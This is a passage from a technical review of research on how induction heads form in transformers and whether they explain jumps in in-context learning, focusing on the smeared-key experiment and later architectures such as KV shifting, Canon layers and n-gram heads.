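Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, asked whether the slow period before the jump helps cause it. The task was similar, but each sequence contained eight items with labels from a set of 32, and the items were vectors of random numbers instead of pictures. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that chose the label. With this larger label set, guessing only among the labels in the sequence raised accuracy from about 3% (one in 32) to 12.5% (one in eight).

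During this slow phase, the network learned to predict labels that were present and to attend to labels in general. Attention to the previous token in the first layer, and to the correct label in the second, appeared only at the jump. These changes occurred in a very similar order in all six runs.

Reddy then built a reduced model with three attention parameters, which controlled attention to the previous token, matching, and attention to labels in general. The jump still occurred with the last parameter fixed at zero, so it doesn't require general attention to labels. The other two parameters describe only an induction head, and together with the MLP they were enough to reproduce both the jump and the way the full network's behaviour depended on its training data.

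The slow phase also helped training reach the in-context solution. Reddy removed this phase by using only eight labels in total, so that every label appeared in every sequence and guessing among those present gave no advantage. Only two of six runs then found the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. The full network also learned the in-context solution reliably only when there were more labels in total than in a single sequence.

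A simplified formula for the loss shows why. The loss depends on three strengths, all zero at the start of training: attention to the previous token, matching, and the alignment between the label vectors and the final layer that reads them. If there are L labels and each sequence contains N of them, the initial slope of the loss with respect to alignment is −(L − N)/(L(2N + 1)). For 32 labels and eight per sequence, this is about −0.044, so training immediately starts to improve the alignment. If L equals N, the slope is zero, and training has no initial tendency to improve it. When the slope is negative, the alignment improves gradually until strengthening the other two suddenly becomes useful, and both then rise quickly.

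On this account, the model first learns to read labels out of the context, which raises accuracy only from 3% to 12.5% but triggers the formation of the induction head. The induction head then produces the much larger gain that follows. The result is therefore evidence that induction heads explain the large jump in accuracy, though not all use of the context.

Language models may not need the same trigger. Reddy notes that many of them use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to read out predictions, which might provide the alignment from the start. But language models trained on natural text also learn cruder uses of the context first. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) studies the same kind of two-layer language model as Hoogland and colleagues. It reports that the model learns skip n-grams, which include the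 skip-trigram rules of one-layer models, before previous-token heads develop.

### A theory of previous-token heads

Neither Singh nor Reddy explains how a previous-token head would form by itself. None of the clamps in Singh and colleagues' study leaves the previous-token step as the only part to learn. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed this step mathematically in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, using a single attention layer trained to output the previous token at each position. They call the result a copy head.

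The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a prior over the network's weights, which makes some attention patterns more probable than others, and calculates how training data changes those probabilities. These patterns are mixtures of two extremes, equal attention to every position and attention only to the previous token. Equal attention is the default for a softmax because it results when all the scores are the same. Attention only to the previous token requires large differences between scores, which the prior makes improbable, but it fits the data much better, and that advantage grows with the number of training sequences.

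There are two separate patterns, one close to equal attention and one close to pure copying. At a critical amount of data, the second becomes more probable than the first, so the most probable pattern changes abruptly. In the researchers' main example, this happens at about 300 training sequences, and networks trained in the usual way switched abruptly at about the same point. For long sequences of length L, the critical amount grows in proportion to L(ln L)², so going from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples the data required. When the researchers replaced the softmax with a linear function, the copying pattern emerged gradually.

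The theory predicts that the network moves from equal attention to copying, but it models only one layer, so it can't predict whether previous-token heads form before induction heads. Its transition also depends on the size of the training set rather than training time. It rewards the network directly for reproducing the previous token, which ordinary language-model training does not do. Lavie and colleagues call a two-layer model the natural next step, partly to find out whether an induction head changes the character of the transition.

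The theory adds a second possible source of abruptness to the argument about timing. In Singh and colleagues' account, the phase change is sharp because several parts of the circuit depend on one another. If a previous-token head can appear abruptly without any induction head, then sharpness alone doesn't show which part of the circuit caused a jump.

The experiments differ on whether previous-token attention develops before the induction head. In Reddy's network, previous-token attention and matching appeared together at the jump. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, previous-token attention began to increase earlier, while the model was learning common phrases, and continued to strengthen as the induction heads formed. The difference probably comes from the data. In Reddy's task, information about the previous token is useless until another head can match against it, whereas in ordinary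 text it helps at once, because the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone.

That early benefit should hardly affect the in-context learning score, since the two preceding words are available at both token 50 and token 500. We would therefore expect the order seen in natural text if previous-token heads first form for local prediction and the score rises only when induction heads begin to use them as well. This order is good evidence against previous-token heads as an independent source of the gain. No comparable evidence exists for the name-mover heads and other combinations that larger models develop over the same few billion tokens, and these remain the most serious alternative to induction heads as an explanation of the jump in those models.

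## The smeared-key experiment

Observing more training runs can't separate the effect of induction heads from that of other mechanisms that develop in the same few billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single attention layer can perform induction, and compared in-context learning with and without the change. Their co-perturbation argument is based on this comparison.

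Ordinary transformers need a second layer for induction only because a first-layer key contains no information about the preceding token. The smeared key supplies that information directly.

### How one layer can perform induction

In an ordinary head, each position j has a key k(j). A smeared-key head replaces it with a blend of that key and the one before it:

k′(j) = s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j − 1)

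Here s is a number between 0 and 1. Each head has its own s, given by the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−α)). Training adjusts α, which can be any real number, along with the other weights. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same. Queries and values don't change at any position.

If s is close to 1, the head behaves like an ordinary one, and if s is close to 0, the key at each position mainly describes the previous token. The change allows induction but doesn't force it, because training can keep s high in any head that works better that way.

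Suppose the model has processed "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached another "Mrs". A single smeared-key head can complete the name as follows:

1. At "Dursley", the head blends the key of "Dursley" with the key of "Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", the head computes a query that matches the key of "Mrs".
3. The blended key at "Dursley" contains enough of the "Mrs" key to score highly, so the head attends to "Dursley".
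4. The value at "Dursley" is not blended, so it still represents "Dursley", and the output matrix turns it into a higher logit for that token.

Suppose the query scores 8 against the key of "Mrs" and 0 against every other key. The score is a dot product, so the score of a blended key is the same blend of the two original scores. With s = 0.1, "Dursley" scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The earlier "Mrs" scores 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8, assuming some other word came before it. After the softmax, this difference of 6.4 gives "Dursley" e^6.4, or about 600, times as much attention as the earlier "Mrs".

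| s | Score of the earlier "Mrs" | Score of "Dursley" | Ratio of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | About 3,000 to 1 for "Mrs" |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 | About 25 to 1 for "Dursley" |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | About 600 to 1 for "Dursley" |

The head must therefore learn an s well below one half. At exactly one half, it attends equally to "Mrs" and "Dursley" and copies both. Even at 0.1, some attention goes to every other token in the text. If the text has 500 tokens and all except "Dursley" and the two copies of "Mrs" score 0, "Dursley" gets about 73% of the attention. Training could increase this share by strengthening the match with "Mrs".

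Blending only the keys matters. If the values were blended the same way, with s = 0.1, the head would still find the right position, but nine tenths of what it copied would be "Mrs".

Smearing the keys produces a cruder version of the ordinary induction circuit. A previous-token head writes information about the previous token into separate dimensions, so an induction head can read it and ignore the token at that position. A smeared key adds the two tokens' keys together in the same dimensions, so they can interfere. It also reaches back only one position, and the query in a one-layer model describes only the current token. The head therefore can't match on two preceding tokens, which the induction heads in Redwood's two-layer models did.

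Whether such a head counts as an induction head depends on the definition. The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes a mechanistic definition, based on the two-head circuit, from the behavioural one that Olsson and colleagues introduced. A head in a one-layer smeared-key model can meet only the behavioural definition, so the experiment tests the behaviour and not the usual circuit. The behavioural definition is still the relevant one here, because the hypothesis is about what induction contributes to in-context learning, however the model carries it out.

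### What each explanation predicts

Olsson and colleagues reason that if induction heads are the main mechanism, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change. They are less sure that smearing would make deeper models go through it earlier. Those models can already form induction heads, so smearing only gives them one part of the circuit in advance. If another part takes longest to learn, the timing might hardly change.

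In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later studied a minimal task in a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found experimentally that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. If so few dimensions control the process, supplying part of the circuit could plausibly have a large effect on when the head forms.

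Olsson and colleagues also considered what would happen if induction heads were only one of several major causes. In that case, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Suppose an ordinary two-layer model gains 0.3 nats during the phase change, 0.2 from induction heads and 0.1 from other combinations of heads. If smearing helps only induction heads, the score should rise by 0.2 nats early and by another 0.1 at the usual time. A one-layer model with smeared keys should gain only the 0.2.

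The table compares these predictions with those of the other explanations for the timing.

| Explanation of the ordinary gain | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers, smeared keys |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce nearly all of it | The gain appears | The gain may come earlier |
| Induction heads are one of several major causes | Part of the gain appears | Part comes earlier, the rest at the usual time |
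| It requires composition between layers | No gain | The gain comes at the usual time |
| The training schedule or data order alone sets its timing | No clear prediction | The gain comes at the usual time |

### The results

Olsson and colleagues trained each smeared-key model in the same way as an ordinary control of the same size. The smeared-key models otherwise matched the small models in the rest of the study. The change adds one trained number per head, or 12 in a one-layer model with millions of other weights, so extra capacity is very unlikely to explain a difference between a smeared-key model and its control.

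The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, unlike the ordinary one-layer model, and developed in-context learning that the ordinary model lacked. Both two-layer models went through the phase change, but the one with smeared keys did so earlier. According to the paper's introduction, the formation of induction heads shifted together with the gain in in-context learning. Co-perturbation requires this, since a gain that shifted without the heads would be evidence against the hypothesis.

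These results fit the first row of the table best. However, Olsson and colleagues present them as curves and don't state how much earlier the two-layer model changed or what share of the usual gain the one-layer model achieved. They say in the heading of their argument that the improvement "shifts in a precisely matching way", but it's hard to judge how precise the match is without these figures. The missing share matters more, because a one-layer model that gained two thirds of the usual amount would support the second row.

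The paper is also inconsistent about which models the researchers tested. The main text says that in-context learning forms earlier "for two-layer and larger models", but the model description says that they present smeared-key models only with one and two layers. They may have trained larger ones without presenting them, but the study's total of 34 models does not seem to include any. If the researchers retrained all twelve small models on books, the small, retrained and full-scale models add up to 30, and the remaining four would be two smeared-key models and two controls.

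The argument depends on four training runs, one per model. None of the ordinary one-layer models in the study showed the gain in in-context learning, so lucky starting weights are unlikely to explain why the smeared-key one-layer model did. The evidence that smeared keys made the gain come earlier in the two-layer model is weaker, because the timing could also vary by chance between runs.

### What the results count against

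The smeared-key model went through the phase change with only one attention layer, where no head can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. This is good evidence that the in-context learning gain doesn't require a general ability to combine heads across layers.

In an ordinary model, however, an induction head gets the previous token's identity through composition with a previous-token head. Smearing builds this information into the key formula. The gain in in-context learning requires access to the information, and composition is the usual way to get it.

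A small experiment described in *1 layer induction heads and some research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this distinction. The researcher trained small models on sequences with a repeating block of random tokens, and ran a single layer's two heads in sequence, so the second could read the first's output. Induction formed slightly earlier than in a two-layer model. It didn't form when the two heads ran in parallel, as they do in a normal layer. The sequential version is close to a two-layer model, as the researcher partly concedes, but the result still suggests that one-layer models fail because information about the previous token isn't available in time for a head to use it.

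The smeared-key experiment shows that a model can achieve the gain without composition, but it doesn't rule out that composition contributes in ordinary models. Larger models may also benefit from other combinations of heads.

The two-layer result is evidence that neither the training schedule nor the data order fully explains when the phase change happens. The smeared-key model and its control processed the same examples in the same order, with the same warm-up, so if either factor alone had determined the timing, both models would have changed at the same point in training. The schedule could still affect how early both changed.

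### What else smearing changes

An intervention shows that one thing causes another only if it can't produce the effect in some other way. If a school introduces a new textbook and also lengthens its lessons, and test scores rise, the changes probably caused the rise, but nobody can tell how much is due to the book. The smeared-key experiment has a similar problem. Olsson and colleagues changed the key formula in every head to make induction easier, but heads can also use the previous token's identity for other purposes.

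In a one-layer model, for example, an ordinary head can learn the skip-trigram rule that if "York" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", then "Manhattan" is more likely to come next. The key at "York" contains no information about the preceding word, so the head also responds to "Duke of York". With smeared keys, the head can respond more strongly to "York" when it follows "New".

Suppose the query at "in" scores 4 against both "New" and "York" and 0 against "of", and s is 0.5. "York" then scores 4 in "New York" but only 2 in "Duke of York", so the head gives it about seven times as much attention in the first phrase. The head is using context better without doing induction, since it doesn't need an earlier "in" or copy what followed one. This would probably help more at token 500 than at token 50, because more such phrases have appeared by then.

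If skip-trigrams become precise enough, the in-context learning score rises without any contribution from induction heads. A one-layer model with smeared keys could get part of its gain from induction and part from more precise skip-trigrams. Its control gets neither, so comparing the two models measures only the combined gain.

The same problem weakens the test for a partial role in two-layer models. The test works only if smearing speeds up induction heads and leaves the other mechanisms on their usual schedule. If the others also benefit from the previous token's identity, they may develop early too. The in-context learning score would then rise in a single early jump, just as it would if induction heads produced all of the in-context learning. A mechanism that is useful only when induction heads are present would also develop earlier when they do.

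Smearing might speed up training as a whole. In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model, the stage in which the model learned common phrases came before the induction heads. If smeared keys shorten that stage, later stages could start sooner. A general speed-up should also make the loss at token 50 fall earlier, so comparing that loss with and without smearing would help test this.

*using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes smeared-key heads doing something else. The researcher trained tiny attention-only models on 24-letter sequences made of a six-letter block repeated four times. In the one-layer smeared-key model, two of the four heads copied the letter from five places back, which in a six-letter cycle is always the next letter. The other two attended to the last few letters and made the model less likely to predict them,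 because those letters were not due to appear again yet.

The smeared-key model performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer model on the training task, with a test loss of 1.24 compared with 1.40 for the two-layer model. But the two had learned different methods. The researcher gave both models one six-letter block followed by a different one, and measured their loss on a continuation that repeated the second block. The smeared-key model had a loss of 0.73, while the two-layer model had a loss of 6.42 and favoured a return to the first block.

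This is a reason not to infer a shared mechanism from a similar score. But it's weak evidence that smearing itself helps mechanisms other than induction, because the two-layer model also had heads that suppressed recent letters. The researcher thinks this suppression is useful only because the model has so few letters to choose from, so language models may have little use for it.

There is also some reason to think induction produced much of the gain in the Anthropic one-layer model. Each skip-trigram rule applies to particular words, so a model has to learn many of them from different examples, and the benefit should build up gradually. But once a head can match and copy, it can complete almost any repeated phrase. An abrupt change is therefore easier to explain by induction than by better skip-trigrams. This argument supports induction as a major contributor but doesn't show how much of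 the gain it produced.

One way to narrow this down would be to smear the values instead of the keys. A head that attends to a position would then also receive the token before it, but it still couldn't find the token that followed an earlier "Mrs". If this version showed no jump, it would be much harder to attribute the original result to previous-token information in general.

Another option is to smear the keys of only a few heads. This would be closer to the work of Singh and colleagues, who clamped only chosen parts of the circuit. They also checked which layer produced the correct answers. When they cut the first layer's direct connection to the output but left the second layer's attention and values intact, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. This showed that the first-layer heads weren't solving the task by themselves.

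Researchers could run a similar check on the smeared-key models by removing the induction heads and measuring how much of the new in-context learning disappears. Olsson and colleagues don't use this test in this part of their argument, and they don't give the values of s that the heads learned. If only a few heads had a low s and the rest stayed close to ordinary heads, previous-token information would have had fewer other uses, and the objection would be weaker.

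### How strong the evidence is

Olsson and colleagues call induction heads the "minimal mechanism", meaning the least a transformer needs for the large gain in in-context learning. The comparison between the one-layer models comes close to supporting this. An ordinary one-layer model, with its simple copying and skip-trigrams, doesn't make the gain, but one with the previous token added to its keys does. However, the experiment identifies this added information as the minimal ingredient, which supports induction heads as the mechanism only if the model uses the information mainly for induction.

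The claim about a minimal mechanism also implies little about a model that has more than the minimum. Olsson and colleagues accept that induction heads may not explain all in-context learning in larger models, and that the mechanism might change later in training. A large model could rely on induction heads during the phase change and then on something else.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence from this experiment as "medium, interventional" for small models, with or without MLPs, and "weak, interventional" for large ones. It gives the same ratings for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it. The two claims should probably have different ratings. The experiment is good evidence that induction contributes something, but the objection that models may use smeared keys for other purposes applies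 directly to the claim that induction accounts for most of the gain.

For large models, the researchers rated this evidence "weak", below the "medium" they gave to the evidence from timing, even though interventions are normally the stronger kind of evidence. Their explanation is that smearing makes a bigger difference in small models. Large models already have many layers in which to form induction heads, so they have less to gain from an easier way to form them. They also have more heads that could use the previous token in other ways, so a shift in timing would be harder to interpret. Even the "weak" rating depends on extrapolation, because the researchers present no smeared-key model with more than two layers. Later designs such as the one in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) also change attention so that one layer can perform induction.

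In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the experiment more weight. They point out that removing an induction head from a finished model only shows whether the model needs the head at that point in training, not whether the formation of induction heads caused in-context learning to develop. In their view, the smeared-key experiment addresses this stronger claim because it intervenes on the formation itself. They also describe it as a forerunner of later methods that change a model's architecture or training to control where a mechanism forms.

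This is a fair account of why the experiment is valuable, since changing how heads form can test a claim about development and removing them can't. But the survey repeats the claim in the Olsson paper's main text that the change comes earlier in "deeper models", and its case study doesn't discuss whether smearing helps other mechanisms. Elsewhere, Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern about steering, a technique that alters a model's activations to change its behaviour. They warn that steering can affect several features at once and produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route.

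The smeared-key experiment has been compared to a "forked run", in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint, vary a single factor and compare the resulting models. Strictly, though, the smeared-key models and their controls are separate runs, not branches of one run. They differ only in the key formula, which every head uses, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of that formula than about the effect of induction heads alone.

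## Later architectures that give attention the previous token

Several later architectures also give attention direct access to the previous token, mostly to improve language model performance. Some of these models have billions of parameters, so researchers could in principle use them to repeat the smeared-key experiment at a scale that Olsson and colleagues never tried. They would have to track both the prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score during training, with and without the change. None of the studies below reports both for a language model, and most show only that access to the previous token improves the final model.

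### What a single layer cannot do

The smeared-key experiment relies on the fact that ordinary one-layer models don't form induction heads. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a model must grow with the length of the text to perform induction. Their proof allows queries, keys and values to be any function of a token and its position, and the prediction to be any function of the layer's output. The result therefore still holds if the model uses a different position encoding or has an MLP after the attention layer.

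The proof doesn't cover smeared keys, though. It uses a text of alternating markers and bits, and relies on each bit getting the same attention score whichever marker comes before it. A smeared key makes the score depend on that marker.

The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't show that a particular model is too small. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, measured the required size in a copying test on sequences of 500 tokens. A one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128, while a two-layer transformer needed only 16. Allen-Zhu points out that a single layer can gather most of the context into one position, and the MLP can then do the lookup. Such a model would perform induction without an induction head. No head would attend specifically to the right token, so the model's prefix-matching scores would stay low.

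### KV shifting attention

Mingyu Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan set out to make induction easier to learn. Their design, in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, blends both keys and values with those of the previous token:

k′(j) = α₁k(j) + α₂k(j − 1)

v′(j) = β₁v(j) + β₂v(j − 1)

Each head, or each group of heads that shares keys and values, has its own four coefficients. α₁ and β₁ start as random numbers between 0 and 1, with α₂ = 1 − α₁ and β₂ = 1 − β₁. Training can then change all four freely, even making them negative, whereas smearing always makes each key a weighted average of two keys and doesn't change the value vectors.

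With α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1 and β₂ = 0, each position has the previous token's key and its own value. Xu and colleagues prove that one layer with one head can then perform induction exactly. They define induction as a weighted average of earlier tokens. A token gets more weight the better its predecessor matches the current token, and slightly less the farther back it is.

The equivalent construction with ordinary attention uses two layers and twice the width, because the first layer must write the previous token into separate dimensions. It is also slightly inexact, since the first layer's softmax never puts all the attention weight on the previous token. But the researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved that ordinary attention needs the extra layer and width. The proof doesn't use the shifted values, so it applies almost unchanged to a smeared key with s close to 0.

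#### Tests on random sequences

To test the effect of depth, Xu and colleagues trained models with a width of 1,024 on random sequences of up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000. Whenever a token recurred, the same token followed it as the first time. One ordinary layer struggled to learn this rule, although it was eight times as wide as the layer that succeeded in Allen-Zhu's test. The tasks differ, but the result suggests that a layer can be large enough for induction and still not learn it.

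Two ordinary layers and one layer with KV shifting both learned the rule perfectly, but the KV-shifting layer learned it much faster. Four ordinary layers were no faster than two. In a second test with a width of only 8, two ordinary layers did much worse than one KV-shifting layer, despite having twice as many parameters.

These are the study's closest results to co-perturbation, because the researchers measured induction accuracy throughout training. With the change, induction appeared earlier. But the models had only induction to learn, so the tests can't show whether in-context learning on ordinary text would also improve earlier.

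Another test bears on whether access to the previous token speeds up learning in general. The models had to memorise about 200 rules of the form "after x₁ and x₂ comes x₃", and KV shifting made no difference. This is some evidence against a general speed-up, but an ordinary head can already attend to the previous token, so the shift could add little here. The test also doesn't cover the more precise skip-trigrams that smeared keys make possible.

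#### Language models

The two largest comparisons used models with 2.9 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens and models with 19 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. KV shifting raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5 to 38.6 in the smaller model and from 38.1 to 38.8 in the larger one. The smaller model with KV shifting matched its control's final average after 340 billion tokens. KV shifting also lowered loss in models with 1.5, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters, it did so for all five random seeds.

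Xu and colleagues interpret these gains as a sign that learning induction heads matters for language modelling. They also say that the change improves in-context learning, citing results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 2.9-billion-parameter model with KV shifting scored 40.9% and its control scored 37.3%. Without examples, they scored 37.1% and 33.1%. The examples added 3.8 percentage points with KV shifting and 4.1 without it, so the model with KV shifting was better overall but didn't benefit more from the examples. The study doesn't report any model's in-context learning score, which is a different measure.

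KV shifting also made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.01, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged with all five seeds, while the version with KV shifting did not. The researchers suggest that blending neighbouring keys and values makes optimisation smoother. If so, smoother optimisation, rather than induction, may explain part of the lower loss.

The learned coefficients show how the 2.9-billion-parameter model used the change, which the smeared-key experiment left unclear. The model has 128 sets of keys and values. The table groups these sets by which token has the larger coefficient, and lists what a head in each group would mainly retrieve if its query matched "Mrs" in "Mrs Dursley".

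| Key mainly from | Value mainly from | Retrieved token | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | Current token | "Mrs" | 50 |
| Previous token | Current token | "Dursley" | 17 |
| Current token | Previous token | The token before "Mrs" | 9 |
| Previous token | Previous token | "Mrs", read one position late | 52 |

Only the arrangement in the second row suits one-layer induction. The random initial values would put about 32 sets in each row, and the second row has 17, so training moved the model away from this arrangement overall. Some of the 17 may still be important induction heads, and a 32-layer model can also build the ordinary two-head circuit. But the counts don't suggest that the model used the shift mainly for induction. The coefficients alone aren't enough to determine this, and the researchers didn't measure prefix matching.

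Xu and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with only the keys or only the values shifted. The keys-only model is close to a smeared-key model, and the values-only model is the control that the smeared-key experiment lacked. Training lasted 10 billion tokens, as in the small Anthropic models, so it probably covered the period in which induction heads form. The researchers conclude that both shifts are important, but they compared only the loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether either shift changed when induction heads formed.

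### Canon layers

A Canon layer adds to each vector a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and three preceding positions, with separate learned weights for every dimension. Allen-Zhu puts up to four in each transformer layer: one before the attention heads, one on their queries, keys and values, one before the MLP, and one inside the MLP. This is a much broader change than smearing the keys.

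Canon layers make simple induction easier for a shallow model. In the copying test, one layer with Canon needed a width of 16, the same as two ordinary layers. But in deeper models, most of the benefit seems to come from something other than easier simple induction. Allen-Zhu trained models on shuffled lists of links between items and asked which item comes k links after a given one, without letting the model write out intermediate steps. Following one link is a form of induction. In some runs, Canon layers barely changed the learning curve for one link but greatly improved performance on 2 to 16 links. Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the improvement.

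Allen-Zhu argues that an eight-layer model has enough layers to learn one-link retrieval easily with or without Canon layers, which mainly speed up the learning of computations that build on it. A model can therefore gain a lot from nearby tokens without learning simple retrieval any earlier, which is a reason not to attribute a deep model's gains to earlier induction heads. The comparison doesn't directly test single-token induction, though, because each item in that version of the task was five to seven tokens long.

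Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested the design in transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, Canon layers raised the MMLU score from 60.6% to 62.4%, and the model reached the control's final score with about 28% fewer tokens. The models with Canon layers also used rotary position encoding, which tells attention how far apart tokens are, on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the large runs don't show how much each change contributed.

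The study did test whether the finished models could retrieve information from the context. The prompt gave five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and the model had to give the first person's. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers with and without Canon layers scored at least 99.5%. With 4,000 tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% with the Canon design and 39.8% without it. Some prompts of this length exceeded the training window, so the change in position encoding may explain part of this large improvement. Allen-Zhu reports neither prefix-matching scores nor the in-context learning score over training, so these results aren't co-perturbation evidence either.

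### Short convolutions

Canon layers extend an older idea, the short convolution, which mixes each vector with the few before it. Many alternatives to ordinary attention use short convolutions, including H3 and Mamba. Both are state-space models, which compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size.

Gated linear attention (GLA), another model with a fixed-size memory, helps explain why the mixing helps with induction. GLA stores a matrix S. At each token, it shrinks S and adds vkᵀ, the product of the new value and key. Multiplying S by a query returns the stored values whose keys match the query. Without mixing, each key is paired with the value of its own token, so a query for "Mrs" returns "Mrs". A convolution that blends the previous token's key into the current one also pairs the key of "Mrs" with the value of "Dursley", so the query can return "Dursley".

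On Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks, removing the short convolution from Mamba2 reduced its performance to about that of GLA without a convolution. Adding Canon layers to GLA increased the number of links it could follow from one to four. These results show that mixing neighbouring tokens also helps models that don't use ordinary attention.

The later architectures don't show that access to the previous token is enough for a model to use its context reliably. All the fixed-memory models in Allen-Zhu's large runs had short convolutions, but with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best one with 8 billion parameters found the right birth year only 68.2% of the time. Both transformers of that size scored above 97%. For both kinds of model, the study compared training curves and finished models but didn't track how they learned to perform induction.

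### N-gram heads

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, went further and built the complete attention pattern into the model. Their n-gram head finds every earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and attends equally to the tokens that came next. With n = 1, this is the pattern of an induction head. The pattern is fixed, so the model learns only how to use what the head retrieves.

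The language models had 340 million parameters and were trained on 7 billion tokens. In each modified model, two groups of heads that matched one, two and three tokens replaced two ordinary layers, which kept the number of parameters about the same. With this change, the transformer's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, fell from 16.96 to 15.82, which means the loss fell by about 0.07 nats.

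In GLA, the full set of heads lowered perplexity from 15.65 to 15.24, but heads that matched only one token lowered it to 15.54. Most of that benefit came from matching longer phrases, which a single smeared-key layer can't do. Ordinary attention can match them with more than one layer, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for a phrase of any fixed length.

N-gram heads could provide a cleaner test than smeared keys, because they add induction itself, while smeared keys add previous-token information that a head might use for something else. If induction produces the jump in in-context learning, most of the jump should come much earlier in a model with n-gram heads, as soon as the model learns to use what they retrieve. But Akyürek and colleagues report only final perplexity for their language models. Their results show that built-in induction helps even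 a transformer that could learn it, but they don't show how it affects the timing of in-context learning.

### Measuring the heads during training

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, tracked previous-token and induction heads during training, though in a synthetic task. Each sequence consists of random vectors. The last vector correlates with one earlier vector, and the model has to output a transformed copy of the vector that follows the earlier one. In transformers with 2 to 32 layers, the scores for both types of head rose at the same time as the loss dropped. Different training settings changed when and how sharply the loss dropped, but the scores still rose with the drop whenever a model solved the task.

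This result has the form of co-perturbation, since the heads and the performance changed together. But the researchers designed the task to require matching and copying, so the result can't show how much induction contributes when a model has other ways to use its context.

Xu and colleagues released their 2.9-billion-parameter language model and its control, and Allen-Zhu released the 16 transformers from the large runs. Other researchers could measure induction heads and the in-context learning score in these finished models, but they couldn't tell when either developed. Allen-Zhu did run benchmarks during training, but they were at least 8 billion tokens apart, so the first probably came after the induction heads had formed. Properly repeating the smeared-key experiment would require new training runs with many checkpoints in the first few billion tokens.

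## Moving induction heads by changing the data and the batches

Researchers can also shift when induction heads form without changing the architecture, by changing the training data or how much text the model processes at each step. These changes give no head a new source of information, whereas smeared keys gave one to every head. If induction heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in the in-context learning score should shift by a matching amount.

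### A formula for when the heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama and two colleagues at Georgetown University trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text each. They varied the number of sequences in a batch (B) and the number of tokens in a sequence (C), and tracked the prefix-matching score during training. They approximated each curve with three straight lines, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and defined the emergence point as where the rise begins.

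With six Pythia models added, they had 35 emergence points from models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. One formula fits them well:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens before the emergence point. The predictions correlate with the observed values at r = 0.986. This overstates the fit somewhat, because the predicted and observed token counts both include the number of tokens per step, which varied greatly between runs. In a stricter check, the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the number of steps for the rest, and the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation. Model size had no significant effect.

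Both exponents are below 1, so with larger batches, induction heads form after more tokens but fewer steps. Doubling the batch size multiplies the tokens required by 2^0.63, or about 1.55. Since each step now covers twice as many tokens, the model needs about 23% fewer steps.

Pythia models train on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, so the formula predicts e^13.26 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38, or about 574,000 × 79 × 18, which is roughly 0.8 billion tokens. The small Anthropic models process about a million tokens per step in contexts of 8,192 tokens, or around 128 sequences, so the formula predicts about 0.4 billion. The table compares these predictions with what researchers observed and adds two more cases.

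| Training run | Tokens per step | Predicted start | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.1 million | 0.8 billion | Heads present soon after 2 billion |
| Small Anthropic models | About 1 million | 0.4 billion | Window of 1 to 3 billion |
| Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model | 102,000 | 0.12 to 0.2 billion | Induction stage from 0.87 billion |
| Ordinary model trained by Fittschen and colleagues | 16,000 | 39 million | 21 to 42 million |

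The gap for Pythia arises partly because the formula gives the start of the rise, while Tigges and colleagues recorded heads that had already appeared. Their checkpoints were about 2 billion tokens apart.

The formula predicts that induction heads form much earlier than they did in the Anthropic models. It was fitted to contexts of 32 to 2,048 tokens, and these models have a context four times the longest of those. Aoyama and colleagues warn that the formula may fail for long contexts, because finding the right earlier token gets harder while the benefit of extra repetition levels off. They saw signs of this in some of their own long-context runs. But context length can't explain the error for Hoogland and colleagues' model, where the prediction is too early by a factor of at least four for any context between 256 and 2,048 tokens. The formula has no term for the learning rate, the vocabulary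 or the repetitiveness of the data, and any of these could matter.

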